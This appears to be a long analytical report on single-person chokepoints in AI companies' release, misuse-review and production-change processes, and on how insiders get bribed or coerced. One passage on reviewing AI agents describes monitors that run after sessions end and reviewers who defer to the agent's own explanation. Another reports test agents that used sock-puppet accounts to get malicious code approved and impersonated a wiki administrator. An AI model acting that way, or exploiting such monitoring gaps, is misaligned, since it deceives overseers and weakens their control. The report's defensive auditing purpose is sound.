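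These routes prevent one person from burying every complaint, but they have three limits. The main policy guarantees a board recipient for reports about the officer but not for reports about the chief executive, and the alternative executive may well answer to the chief executive. A lenient judgement may also break no rule, so an employee who is right that a decision was reckless could still have no breach to report. Finally, a release can go ahead before the investigation is finished. The board hears about all reports every quarter, and promptly about any that the company confirms and considers a material safety risk, so a report made a week before a release could reach the board months after the release.

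OpenAI relies more on employees to ask for information, whereas Anthropic sends its reports out. Under OpenAI's framework, staff may request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, and any employee can raise concerns about possible violations. An employee who asked could discover that leadership had overridden the group.

Board review can prevent a bad decision if it happens before the decision and the members see more than the executives' summary. At Anthropic, the board and trust must approve the report in advance only when the case rests heavily on competitors' risks. Otherwise they learn of the decision promptly after the executives make it. OpenAI's board has broader power to reverse decisions, but the framework does not require it to review each release beforehand. At both companies, an auditor could check when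 the board received the evidence for the last few models to see whether it had a chance to review them before release.

Other checks are designed to examine decisions after they are made. Anthropic's risk reports must discuss whether certain earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. That review doesn't assess whether the decisions were right, so two compromised executives who followed the procedures would pass it.

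Checks made after the decision still have some value against bribery and coercion. A briber who expects the false pass to be exposed within weeks may gain less from it, and a decider who expects 200 colleagues to read the evidence has a good excuse for refusing. These checks do very little against someone who needs the model available for only a few days.

### The case for one accountable decider

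There is a serious argument for leaving the decision with one person. A single decider can act quickly, for example when a model in use turns out to be dangerous overnight, and everyone knows whom to question afterwards. Committee members can each assume that someone else has checked the difficult part, and later say that they had private doubts. Committees can also delay a good decision until it no longer matters, which is presumably why OpenAI's framework rules out a filibuster.

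OpenAI's recent conduct gives the argument some support. In August it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, and in September it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests. Requiring several signatures for every such decision might have slowed the company down. These cases show that a company can stop when its leadership wants to, though not that one person made the decisions.

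All three were decisions to stop. Speed matters much more for stopping a dangerous model than for releasing a new one, because a release can usually wait a day for another signature. A company can let one person stop a model immediately and require two to release it. Urgent safety fixes are the exception because they also have to go out quickly, so a narrow emergency rule could let one person release them, provided that a second person reviews each fix the next morning.

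The chief executive can remain clearly responsible for every release even if the company also requires someone else's agreement. To keep committee members from hiding behind a group decision, the company can record each member's opinion and reasons before the discussion begins.

A single signature may make responsibility less clear than its defenders suppose. After a disaster, an OpenAI chief executive could say that the advisers had recommended the release, and the advisers could reply that they only gave advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the framework does not list the advisers' recommendation among the things it must publish. The public might never learn whether the chief executive followed the advice. Publishing that fact would improve accountability more than leaving the decision to one person.

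Accountability also works poorly against coercion, because someone whose family is under threat may accept blame to protect them. Even an honest chief executive has strong commercial reasons to release, and the people best placed to hold them to account work for the same company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such decisions at all. An outside regulator with a veto would add a second signatory whom the chief executive could not replace, but a single official at the regulator might then be able to hold up a release.

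Anthropic already accepts part of this reasoning for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that developers restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round the rules on using such models. It is hard to see why a chief executive restricted in this way should still be able to release such a model alone.

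## After release: misuse reviewers, alert reviewers and people with production access

A company makes a release decision once per model, and its chief executive can expect questions about it. After release, staff decide every day which users to ban, which alerts to ignore and what to change in the running system, and few people ever ask about those decisions. With misuse reports, a false pass means failing to act on a dangerous user, and a wrongful stop means banning a harmless user or reporting them to the police.

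### From a flagged conversation to the police

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools search ChatGPT conversations and account activity for signs of violence and other misuse. A trained reviewer reads what the tools flag and the surrounding conversation, then judges whether the user has broken the rules, the case needs closer review, or it is low risk and can be dismissed. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

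A dangerous case reaches the police only if it gets through every step. Suppose there are four steps: a filter, a reviewer, an investigator and a manager who approves referrals. If each drops 10 per cent of the dangerous cases it receives, about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) reach the police. If each also passes on 10 per cent of the harmless cases it receives, one harmless case in 10,000 reaches them. Adding a step protects harmless users, but it also gives one more person the power to close a dangerous case.

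Reviewers see only the conversations that the filter flags, so whoever chooses what to search for has great influence. At one time, OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress and did not see how many disturbing conversations there were.

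The reviewer's step is where one person is most likely to close a case alone. In its description, OpenAI does not specify whether a second person must agree to a dismissal or whether anyone rechecks dismissed cases. Users can appeal a ban, so a wrongful ban may well be reviewed again, but a wrongful dismissal probably won't be, because the user has no reason to complain and a potential victim doesn't know the case existed.

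Reviewers may also have little time to recheck each other's work. In a 2025 statement quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism, OpenAI described its reviewers as a "small team" with authority to ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

OpenAI also has a procedure for AI safety incidents, which can begin with an employee's warning, a user's complaint or a question from the press. The incident section of OpenAI's governance framework does not name the role that decides whether an event counts as an incident and how severe it is, so an auditor would have to ask.

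### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, according to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the outline of what happened to the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

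About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Two summaries of that report differ on who decided against it. According to Fortune (2026), the group did, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, management did. This detail matters most for mapping chokepoints, because a manager who made the decision alone after listening to the group would have been a chokepoint, whereas corrupting one member of a group that decided together might have changed nothing.

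A third version comes from the lawsuits. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended contacting the Canadian police. In the September complaints, the plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators, and that the chief executive ratified this. One complaint makes the allegation about who decided "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

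OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer told Bond that the head of global affairs, who is not a defendant, had no part in the original referral decision and does not manage the investigators. The investigators and the legal department report to the strategy officer himself. The statements Bond quotes do not identify who made the decision. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, British Columbia has since also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities.

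None of these accounts involves anyone being bribed or threatened. If the plaintiffs are right, people responsible for the company's image overruled the people trained to assess threats, and the remedy is to change who decides. If OpenAI is right, the remedy is to change the threshold its staff applied, which turned out to be too strict.

OpenAI has mostly changed the threshold and the detection systems. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account under the new rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular reviews of the automated systems' thresholds and better detection of banned users who come back. The suspect had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after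 her name became public.

These changes may well help, but O'Leary's letter doesn't establish who has the final say or give an overruled investigator another place to take the case. The outside experts add knowledge but don't necessarily add a check, since whoever ignored the investigators could ignore the experts too.

It is also unclear when the new rules took effect. O'Leary wrote in late February that the company had started refining its criteria with experts several months earlier. Global News asked when the changes took effect and reported no answer. If the new rules were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have found the June case by applying them to accounts it had already banned. The letter does not mention such a search. A company that loosens its criteria should recheck the cases it closed under the old ones, because nobody else is likely to reopen them.

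OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no baseline, so the figure could represent a large increase or none (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The most useful number it could include is how often investigators recommended a referral and somebody else refused.

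More referrals would not necessarily be better. Some people write to ChatGPT about violence because they are frightened by the news or working on a novel, and a police visit could do them real harm. Al-Sibai describes an angry reaction in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might report users. A second opinion on decisions to refer and decisions not to refer would protect these users as well as potential victims.

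### One reviewer and a thousand alerts

Suppose Larch's company receives 1,000 misuse alerts a week and has one reviewer, who can read 30 of them. The other 970, or 97 per cent, go unread. Whoever sets the order of the queue determines which alerts those are, and so decides most of the cases, although the reviewer is responsible for them on the organisation chart.

If ten of the 1,000 alerts are about dangerous users and the queue is in random order, the reviewer will find an average of 0.3 of them a week, and none in 74 per cent of weeks. If the ranking puts all ten in the top 30, the same reviewer can find every one, but if a ranking mistake puts them all below thirtieth place, even a perfect reviewer will find none.

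Reading the alerts in order of arrival works badly because the backlog grows by 970 a week. After ten weeks it stands at 9,700, and a new alert would then wait 323 weeks, or more than six years.

Hiring a second reviewer would still leave 94 per cent unread, and reading everything would take 34 people, so the company will probably try to improve the ranking instead. That is sensible, but it makes the engineer who maintains the ranking even more important. The engineer may regard a new weighting as routine maintenance, and the reviewer may never hear about it.

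The reviewer can guard against a bad ranking by choosing a few alerts at random from the bottom of the queue. Suppose the ranking wrongly buries a category of 50 alerts a week. A reviewer who reads the top 25 and picks the other five at random has a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50 in a given week, and about a 93 per cent chance over ten weeks. A single buried alert has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of being picked in a given week, so random picks are little use for finding one case that somebody wanted to hide.

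### Reviewing AI agents at work

AI companies face a similar problem with the agents that write and run code for them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* summarises a University of Oxford and SaferAI analysis of this work. The researchers relied on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they could study how the companies describe their oversight but not how well it works.

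People at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries a week. Pistillo and colleagues found a higher figure, about 50 transcripts, though one summary might cover several transcripts. On either figure, people read a far smaller share of what the monitors flag than the 3 per cent that the invented reviewer reads.

OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. That figure doesn't measure how much people read. The model's review arrives about 30 minutes later. At both companies, monitoring happens after the agent's session has ended, and the risk score can appear after a colleague has approved or merged the code. In that case, the monitor can reveal a problem but not prevent it, and anyone who reads the alert does so later still.

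The human reviewers also depend on the agent for information. An agent submits its code with its own explanation of what it did and why, and Help Net Security reports that reviewers tend to go along with the stated intent. The officers who read only the Larch summary had the same difficulty, though their summary came from a colleague rather than the system under review. Reviewers could work more independently by reading the code and noting what it does before opening the explanation. This would take longer, and agents are already giving reviewers more code to read.

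A second reviewer may not add much independence. As code, tests and documents written by agents accumulate, reviewers use them to judge what is normal. If the agents consistently miss a kind of fault, the tests they write can miss it too, and so will two reviewers who trust those tests.

The people who maintain the monitors also belong on the map. When a company introduces a new model, its monitoring rules still reflect the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. Someone also decides which rules to drop because they have never caught a real problem. Each of these decisions can affect far more alerts than a reviewer will ever read.

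Sometimes the public record doesn't name anyone responsible for a decision. The researchers found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no named role for withdrawing that approval. A company may well have given someone that job privately. If it hasn't, the temporary approval could last indefinitely because nobody thinks they are responsible for ending it.

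### The change to Grok's instructions

Employees with production access can change the live system that users rely on. One of them could undo the effect of every earlier check without having to persuade any reviewer.

xAI's chatbot Grok follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that tells the model how to behave. Changing a system prompt requires no retraining and can affect a very large number of conversations at once. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI disclosed that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions.

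xAI did have a code review process for prompt changes. In code review, a colleague normally examines a change before it takes effect. The company acknowledged that this process "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Whatever annotators, testers and executives had approved before that night, they had approved it with different instructions.

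The company reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, tighten code review and add round-the-clock monitoring, as Gonzales reported for eWeek. It has since published the prompts, so outsiders can look for strange instructions, but this helps only if the published text matches what the model is using. Monitoring can shorten an incident, as long as the person watching is not the person who made the change.

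Stricter code review is the most direct of the three remedies, but its value depends on how xAI enforces it, since somebody got round the review process the company already had. Software that blocks any prompt change until a colleague approves it would be much harder to bypass than a written rule.

xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so it had one warning before the May incident. It did not disclose what happened to the staff involved in the May change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, so outsiders cannot tell whether one person acted alone, or why. Users noticed the May change quickly because Grok raised "white genocide" in absurd places. They might have taken much longer to notice a change that slightly altered its answers on a single topic.

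### Finding these chokepoints in the records

Closed cases are a good place for an auditor to start. Suppose one reviewer at Larch's company closes 400 misuse reports in a month and nobody looks at any of them again. That reviewer is a chokepoint for every dangerous user among the 400, even if all the decisions were right. The auditor should also include cases marked low priority, since a report left at the bottom of the queue for a year is effectively closed.

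Comparing the duty rota with the list of permissions makes it easier to find sole on-call staff. For each hour of the week, the auditor can list who was able to change the live system or silence an alarm, and who else would have heard about it before morning. At Larch's company, a single engineer covers Sunday night, receives all the alerts about changes to the system, and writes the handover note on Monday. A colleague who automatically received the same alerts would not have to rely on that note.

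Emergency access lets an engineer skip the usual approvals when something has gone badly wrong. Waiting for a colleague to wake up could otherwise leave a dangerous fault running for hours. The access becomes a chokepoint if engineers can grant it to themselves and nobody checks their changes afterwards. A company can require a second person's approval for all but the most urgent changes, and a prompt review of those that skip it.

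The auditor should ask how often staff used emergency access in the past year, who reviewed each use and how soon. If staff use it every week, many ordinary changes are probably escaping review. The auditor should also ask who can edit the access log, because a log that an engineer can alter is not independent evidence of what that engineer did.

The same questions apply to people outside engineering. For example, a support agent who can restore a banned account can reverse a reviewer's decision without seeing the conversation behind it, which makes support staff a natural target for bribes. The auditor can compare the list of restored accounts with the list of successful appeals. If an account was restored without a successful appeal, someone other than the person who restored it needs to explain why.

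## Rating exposure: what bribery, harassment and coercion of insiders have looked like

Exposure is how easily an outsider can identify, reach and pressure the person at a chokepoint, and how much the outsider would gain. For example, a chief executive who signs releases and a support agent who can restore banned accounts may both sit at chokepoints, but a stranger could get a private message to the support agent far more easily. A fault tree doesn't account for exposure, since it shows what follows once someone has given in but not how hard it would be to make them do so.

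### Five questions

An analyst can rate each person on the map by asking:

1. Can an outsider identify this person?
2. Can the outsider reach them?
3. Would the outsider gain from the decision?
4. Could the outsider verify that the person complied?
5. Could the two of them escape detection?

People have less reason to offer a bribe if they can't check whether the recipient did what was agreed. This is why secret ballots make it harder to buy votes, both in elections and on review panels.

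The answers depend on who the attacker is and which error they want. A fraudster would gain a lot by getting one misuse reviewer to stay silent, but nothing by changing an outside reviewer's opinion of a risk report. The table rates how exposed five roles are to an attacker who wants a false pass. It assumes an invented company where a single specialist tests each kind of weapon, the release officer's name is public, and nobody rechecks dismissed misuse reports. "High" always means easier or more rewarding for the attacker. The ratings are judgements, and a different company would get different ones.

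| Role | Identify | Reach | Gain | Verify | Escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract annotator | Medium: online job profiles, leaked files | High: works online from home | Low, unless they label much of one dangerous subject | Medium: can send pictures of their labels | High: a false label looks like a mistake |
| Specialist red-teamer | Medium: few experts exist | High: public work address | High: nobody else tests the subject | Low: silence looks the same as finding nothing | High: nobody repeats the tests |
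| Outside reviewer | High: signs reports | High: public work address | Medium: can reassure people but not approve a release | High: the report is public | Medium: others can question the reasoning |
| Release officer | High: public role | Medium: assistants and guards | High: the signature counts | High: the release is public | Low: many colleagues see the evidence |
| Misuse reviewer | Low: no published names | Medium: reachable once found | Medium: matters to a few users | High: the account stays open | High: nobody rechecks dismissals |

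The separate ratings are more useful than their total because they show what a company could change. For example, it can have someone repeat the red-teamer's tests, but it cannot hide its chief executive. The totals are not much use because they are so similar. If low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, all five roles score between 6 and 8 out of 10, and the annotator, who usually has little that a briber would want, ties with a misuse reviewer who could keep a fraud running.

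### What bribers have offered

Almost every case in this section comes from outside AI evaluation. The cases show how people try to corrupt or frighten insiders, and sometimes how much they pay. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because successful bribes and quiet refusals seldom become public.

The closest match to a contract annotator is probably a customer support agent. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) discloses that criminals bribed the cryptocurrency exchange's overseas support agents to steal customers' data that would help the criminals trick those customers. The company refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

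The figure for the bribes comes from a civil complaint, which is weaker evidence. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), the complaint alleges that staff at an Indian office of the outsourcing firm TaskUs were paid $200 for each picture of a customer's account. One of them allegedly took as many as 200 pictures on some days. TaskUs fired 226 people at that office. The complaint claims that the scheme had spread too far for the firm to identify everyone involved. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit" and says it found only two employees who stole customer data.

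Such agents typically earn $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center*. At the $200 per picture alleged in the complaint, one picture paid as much as nine to twelve days of work. Even at $200 for each of the more than 69,000 customers affected, the bribes would have come to about $14 million, less than the ransom demand and a small fraction of the $400 million that Coinbase thought the affair might cost. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

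The Saudi government paid a Twitter employee to look up private details of accounts, including that of an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. He received a watch that he later valued at $42,000 and two payments of $100,000, according to *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. The court sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

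In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried that charge in the wrong state. *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (Raymond, 2026) notes that the ruling left his other convictions in place and that he had left prison a year earlier. *SCOTUS* (2026) puts the wired money at $300,000, but the lower figure is better here because it matches the forfeiture order.

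Twitter required staff to report gifts from people who had business with the company, but the bribed employee did not report the watch. The second $100,000 arrived after he had moved to another job, with a note apologising for the delay. A gift register would miss a payment like that even if every current employee filled it in honestly. He took the first bribe in December 2014 and was arrested in November 2019, so for almost five years he could believe that nobody would catch him.

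Rank and technical skill don't protect a company either. In 2025 an insider at CrowdStrike, a large security firm, shared pictures of his screen with hackers. *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the company dismissed him and maintains that nobody breached its systems. Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone* reports that it also referred the case to the police. The hackers told reporters that they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the network, a figure that Unit 42, a security research group, attributes to them. Nothing public shows that they paid it, and criminals who are recruiting other insiders have a reason to advertise a generous price.

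*'You'll never need to work again'*, by the BBC cyber correspondent Tidy, is the fullest account of an offer. In July 2025 a stranger claiming to represent the ransomware gang Medusa contacted him on the messaging app Signal and offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in exchange for access to his work computer. The stranger raised the offer to 25 per cent, then proposed a deposit of half a bitcoin, worth about $55,000. Tidy did not accept, but after taking advice from a senior editor he played along to see how such deals work. When he stalled after three days, the gang set a deadline, then flooded his phone with login requests, hoping that he would approve one by accident. He said it felt like criminals knocking aggressively at his front door. The BBC cut him off from all its systems as a precaution.

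The gang had also picked the wrong person, since Tidy was a reporter with no special access. He suspects that they mistook him for a security or IT employee. An analyst should therefore consider people who look powerful to outsiders as well as those who hold real power. For example, attackers may approach an AI company's best-known safety researcher when the person they need is a little-known release officer.

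In all four cases the attackers wanted data or access, which they could inspect on delivery. Someone who buys a judgement often has to wait to learn whether the bribe worked. A release officer's approval becomes visible within weeks, but a red-teamer who promises silence might have found nothing to report. That uncertainty should lower what a sensible briber would pay for silence. It doesn't protect a misuse reviewer, because a user whose account stays open can see at once that the bribe worked.

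### When a bribe is large enough

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler considered how to keep police officers and inspectors honest. Their reasoning gives a simple condition. For someone who cares only about money, a bribe B is worth taking if

B > p × L

Here p is the chance of detection and L is what the person would lose if caught. L includes pay they could not earn elsewhere, shares or a pension they would forfeit, fines, prison time and damage to their reputation. If they would also have to give up the bribe, as the Twitter employee did, B must exceed pL/(1 − p), which is only slightly more than pL when p is small.

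Suppose one of Larch's annotators earns $600 a month and has two months left on the contract. Dismissal would cost at most $1,200 in pay, and less if similar work is easy to find. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, any bribe above $120 is worth taking. A permanent employee at the same company would lose $1.5 million, made up of $100,000 a year for five years and $1 million in shares. At the same chance of detection, the bribe would have to exceed $150,000, or 1,250 times as much.

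The actual gap is probably wider, because the annotator is also less likely to be caught. The annotator works from home, may never meet a colleague, and makes honest mistakes that look like deliberate ones. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent instead of 10, the price falls to $24. Even after detection, a company is unlikely to pursue a contractor through a foreign court over a few hundred labels, and a new platform may never learn why the old one dropped the annotator.

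Becker and Stigler proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose, and holding part of that pay back as a pension. This works badly for short contracts. For an annotator with two months left, a $10,000 bribe with a 10 per cent chance of detection is unattractive only if being caught would cost them $100,000, or $50,000 per remaining month. Raising the chance of detection to 50 per cent would cut the required loss to $20,000, which is still far beyond an annotator's pay, but checking more work is a cheaper deterrent than raising wages. Longer contracts would also help, since they give people more to lose.

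Someone who would accept a small bribe isn't necessarily worth bribing. An annotator's 200 labels barely affect a model unless they fall on one narrow subject, and the briber would first have to learn who was labelling that subject. The most worrying people are paid like contractors but control a chokepoint. At Larch's company, these might be the vendor's scheduler, who decides which annotators see the dangerous questions, and the support agent who can restore accounts.

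The condition describes a person without a conscience, so it gives the lowest bribe that might work on anyone. Many people would refuse a hundred times as much, but there is no good public data on how many. The condition also depends on how likely the person thinks they are to be caught, so a company that checks half of all finished work but never mentions it will catch more people than it deters.

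### Pressure without a payment

The best-documented case of wearing down a lone reviewer involved xz Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include and that one volunteer maintained. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and should let someone else take over. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He eventually shared control with Jia Tan, who hid a backdoor in versions released in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered it that March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

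Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The accounts that complained had almost no other history, so they were probably part of the plan. They did not offer the maintainer money or threaten him. He was doing a job that needed several people, and the complaints made him more willing to share control with a helpful stranger. An overworked misuse reviewer might be just as willing to accept help with the queue.

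One of the AI agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 hacking tests used its fake identities in much the same way. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was trying to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. The Decoder reports that one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its supposedly independent review. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

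The xz campaign took more than two years and succeeded. All the behaviour that AISI catalogued fell between 25 and 28 July, and that campaign failed, but an attacker with many agents could tolerate many failures. AISI warns against reading too much into the incident, because permissive test conditions were partly responsible for the behaviour. It also acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

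Other agents have impersonated a real person. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May they began making some edits under what looked like an administrator's name, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a nearly identical Latin one. The administrator was not an evaluator, and the purpose of the disguise is unknown. But a reviewer who receives an instruction under a familiar name can no longer treat the name as proof of who sent it.

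Attackers can also use an insider who never agrees to help. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after months of preparation. The publication Human Resources Director (2026) reports in *Fake job interview behind US$6.3bn Binance heist puts hiring on notice* that they were North Koreans posing as recruiters. The hackers needed an employee's computer, and a sham interview helped them get it, according to *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance also identified a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool as means of the attack. Binance says it has since replenished 98 per cent of the affected assets (*Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, Slashdot, 2026).

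This method would suit an attack on AI specialists, who presumably hear from real recruiters often. It also bypasses the deterrence condition, because an employee who doesn't know they are helping an attacker has no bribe to weigh against the risk. Raising pay or penalties would therefore have no effect.

In March 2026 a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. Gamblers on the prediction market Polymarket had bet on whether a missile would land that day, and the market's rules relied on news reports to settle the bet. The correspondent had no part in the market, but his report was worth a great deal to them. He said that some of them asked him to change it and threatened to kill him when he refused.

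That case shows that some gamblers will threaten a stranger over a factual report. A red-teamer's finding could settle a bet on an AI release date in the same way, so there is more reason to worry about people who place those bets than their motive alone.

AI companies have faced threats too. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after it learned of a threat from someone previously associated with an activist group opposed to advanced AI. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive and then threatening the company's headquarters. According to news reports, neither incident involved a demand about a particular test or release. Both show that some people are willing to target a workplace or a home, and a junior evaluator's home is unlikely to have guards.

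### How threats change the price

Colombian drug traffickers are said to have offered officials a choice of "plata o plomo", silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?*, a 2006 paper by Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, models what happens when a pressure group can use both bribes and punishment. The punishment could be violence, a lawsuit or a smear campaign.

In their model a threat makes refusal expensive, so the group can offer a smaller bribe. The same idea fits into the deterrence condition. If q is the chance that the attacker carries out the threat after a refusal, and H is the harm it would do, the bribe needs to satisfy

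B > p × L − q × H

Suppose the permanent employee whose price was $150,000 would pay $2 million to avoid the harm. If they think there is a 5 per cent chance of it (q = 0.05), the threat is worth $100,000 to the attacker and the necessary bribe falls to $50,000. At 10 per cent, the threat is worth $200,000, which is more than the employee's price, so the attacker need not pay at all. A company can lower q by making threats easy to report and helping the people who receive them.

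An attacker has no reason to carry out a threat once the employee gives in, so the people who get hurt are those who refuse. Few visible attacks could therefore mean either that the threats are working or that nobody is threatening reviewers.

The model's other main result is that threats make office less attractive, and the people with the best alternatives are the first to turn it down. Suppose Larch's company offers $30,000 for a round of virology tests. One virologist could earn $25,000 elsewhere in that time, and a less skilled one could earn $15,000. If each expects threats as bad as losing $8,000, the better virologist declines and the other accepts. The company could keep the better one by paying a little over $3,000 more, but only if it knew why she was hesitating. With perhaps five experts available for each kind of weapon, losing one matters a great deal even if nobody takes a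 bribe.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella also find that when officials control more of value, pressure on them becomes more common and the officials themselves are less able. By that reasoning, release officers and evaluators should become more exposed as AI models become more valuable, even if their jobs stay the same. The theory is about politicians, though, and no study has tested whether threats have driven good evaluators away from AI.

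### Criticism that should not count as harassment

Some hostile attention is a normal part of public life. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that AI safety evaluators resemble what it calls the early "censorship industry". It calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator and says METR's chief executive advocates fringe ideas such as open borders. The chief executive's views on borders have little bearing on whether METR's measurements are sound. But the article also raises fair questions about who funds evaluators and who would benefit if governments gave them more power.

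An evaluator who recorded such an article as harassment would be avoiding scrutiny and making real threats harder to find among complaints about bad press. Publishing a reviewer's home address is harassment, as is contacting them repeatedly after they have asked the sender to stop. Critics are not responsible for everything their readers do, but an evaluator whose name has just appeared in an angry article may still need help with security that week.

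### What makes people in AI easier to find or to tempt

Outside reviewers usually sign their work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) signed METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and said they had worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Readers need this information to judge whether the reviewers were competent and independent, but an attacker could also use it to learn who saw the evidence and roughly how much time they had with it.

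Annotators don't sign anything, but their details can leak. In June 2025 *Business Insider* found that Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, had left internal documents open to anyone with the link. Some listed contractors' private email addresses, and some recorded who was suspected of cheating. In 2026 Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI models, confirmed a security breach, and contractors sued over the exposure of their personal data. A leaked list identifies thousands of people at once, and if it also shows pay or disciplinary trouble, an attacker can use it to choose whom to approach first.

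Betting markets give people with no other interest in AI a financial stake in it. Polymarket has taken bets on when companies will release models and on which company's model will top a public leaderboard at the end of a month. Whoever can delay a release or correct the leaderboard can therefore decide who gets paid. Insiders can also place bets themselves. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

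The size of the bet limits what an outsider would offer. Someone who stands to win $50,000 if a model comes out late could not afford the permanent employee at $150,000, but could easily afford the annotator, who has no power over the date. A specialist on a short contract might be both affordable and useful if their false alarm could delay the release by three weeks. An auditor can ask whether a company forbids staff and contractors to bet on its models. Such a rule is worth having, although it does not bind outsiders.

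Company shares can both increase and reduce an employee's exposure. If a release would raise the share price by 5 per cent, an employee with $1 million in shares gains $50,000 by letting it through, and no suspicious payment appears in anyone's bank account. But shares that the employee would forfeit on dismissal also increase L, which makes an outsider's bribe less attractive, though it also makes the employee more reluctant to displease the company.

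### Pressure from the employer

An employer would rate high on nearly every question in the exposure method. It knows who its reviewers are, can speak to them at any time, gains from a quick release and can check whether they complied. It also has less need to hide than a criminal does, because dismissing someone is often lawful and can look like ordinary management. This doesn't show that any particular dismissal was improper, and employers have good reasons to enforce confidentiality.

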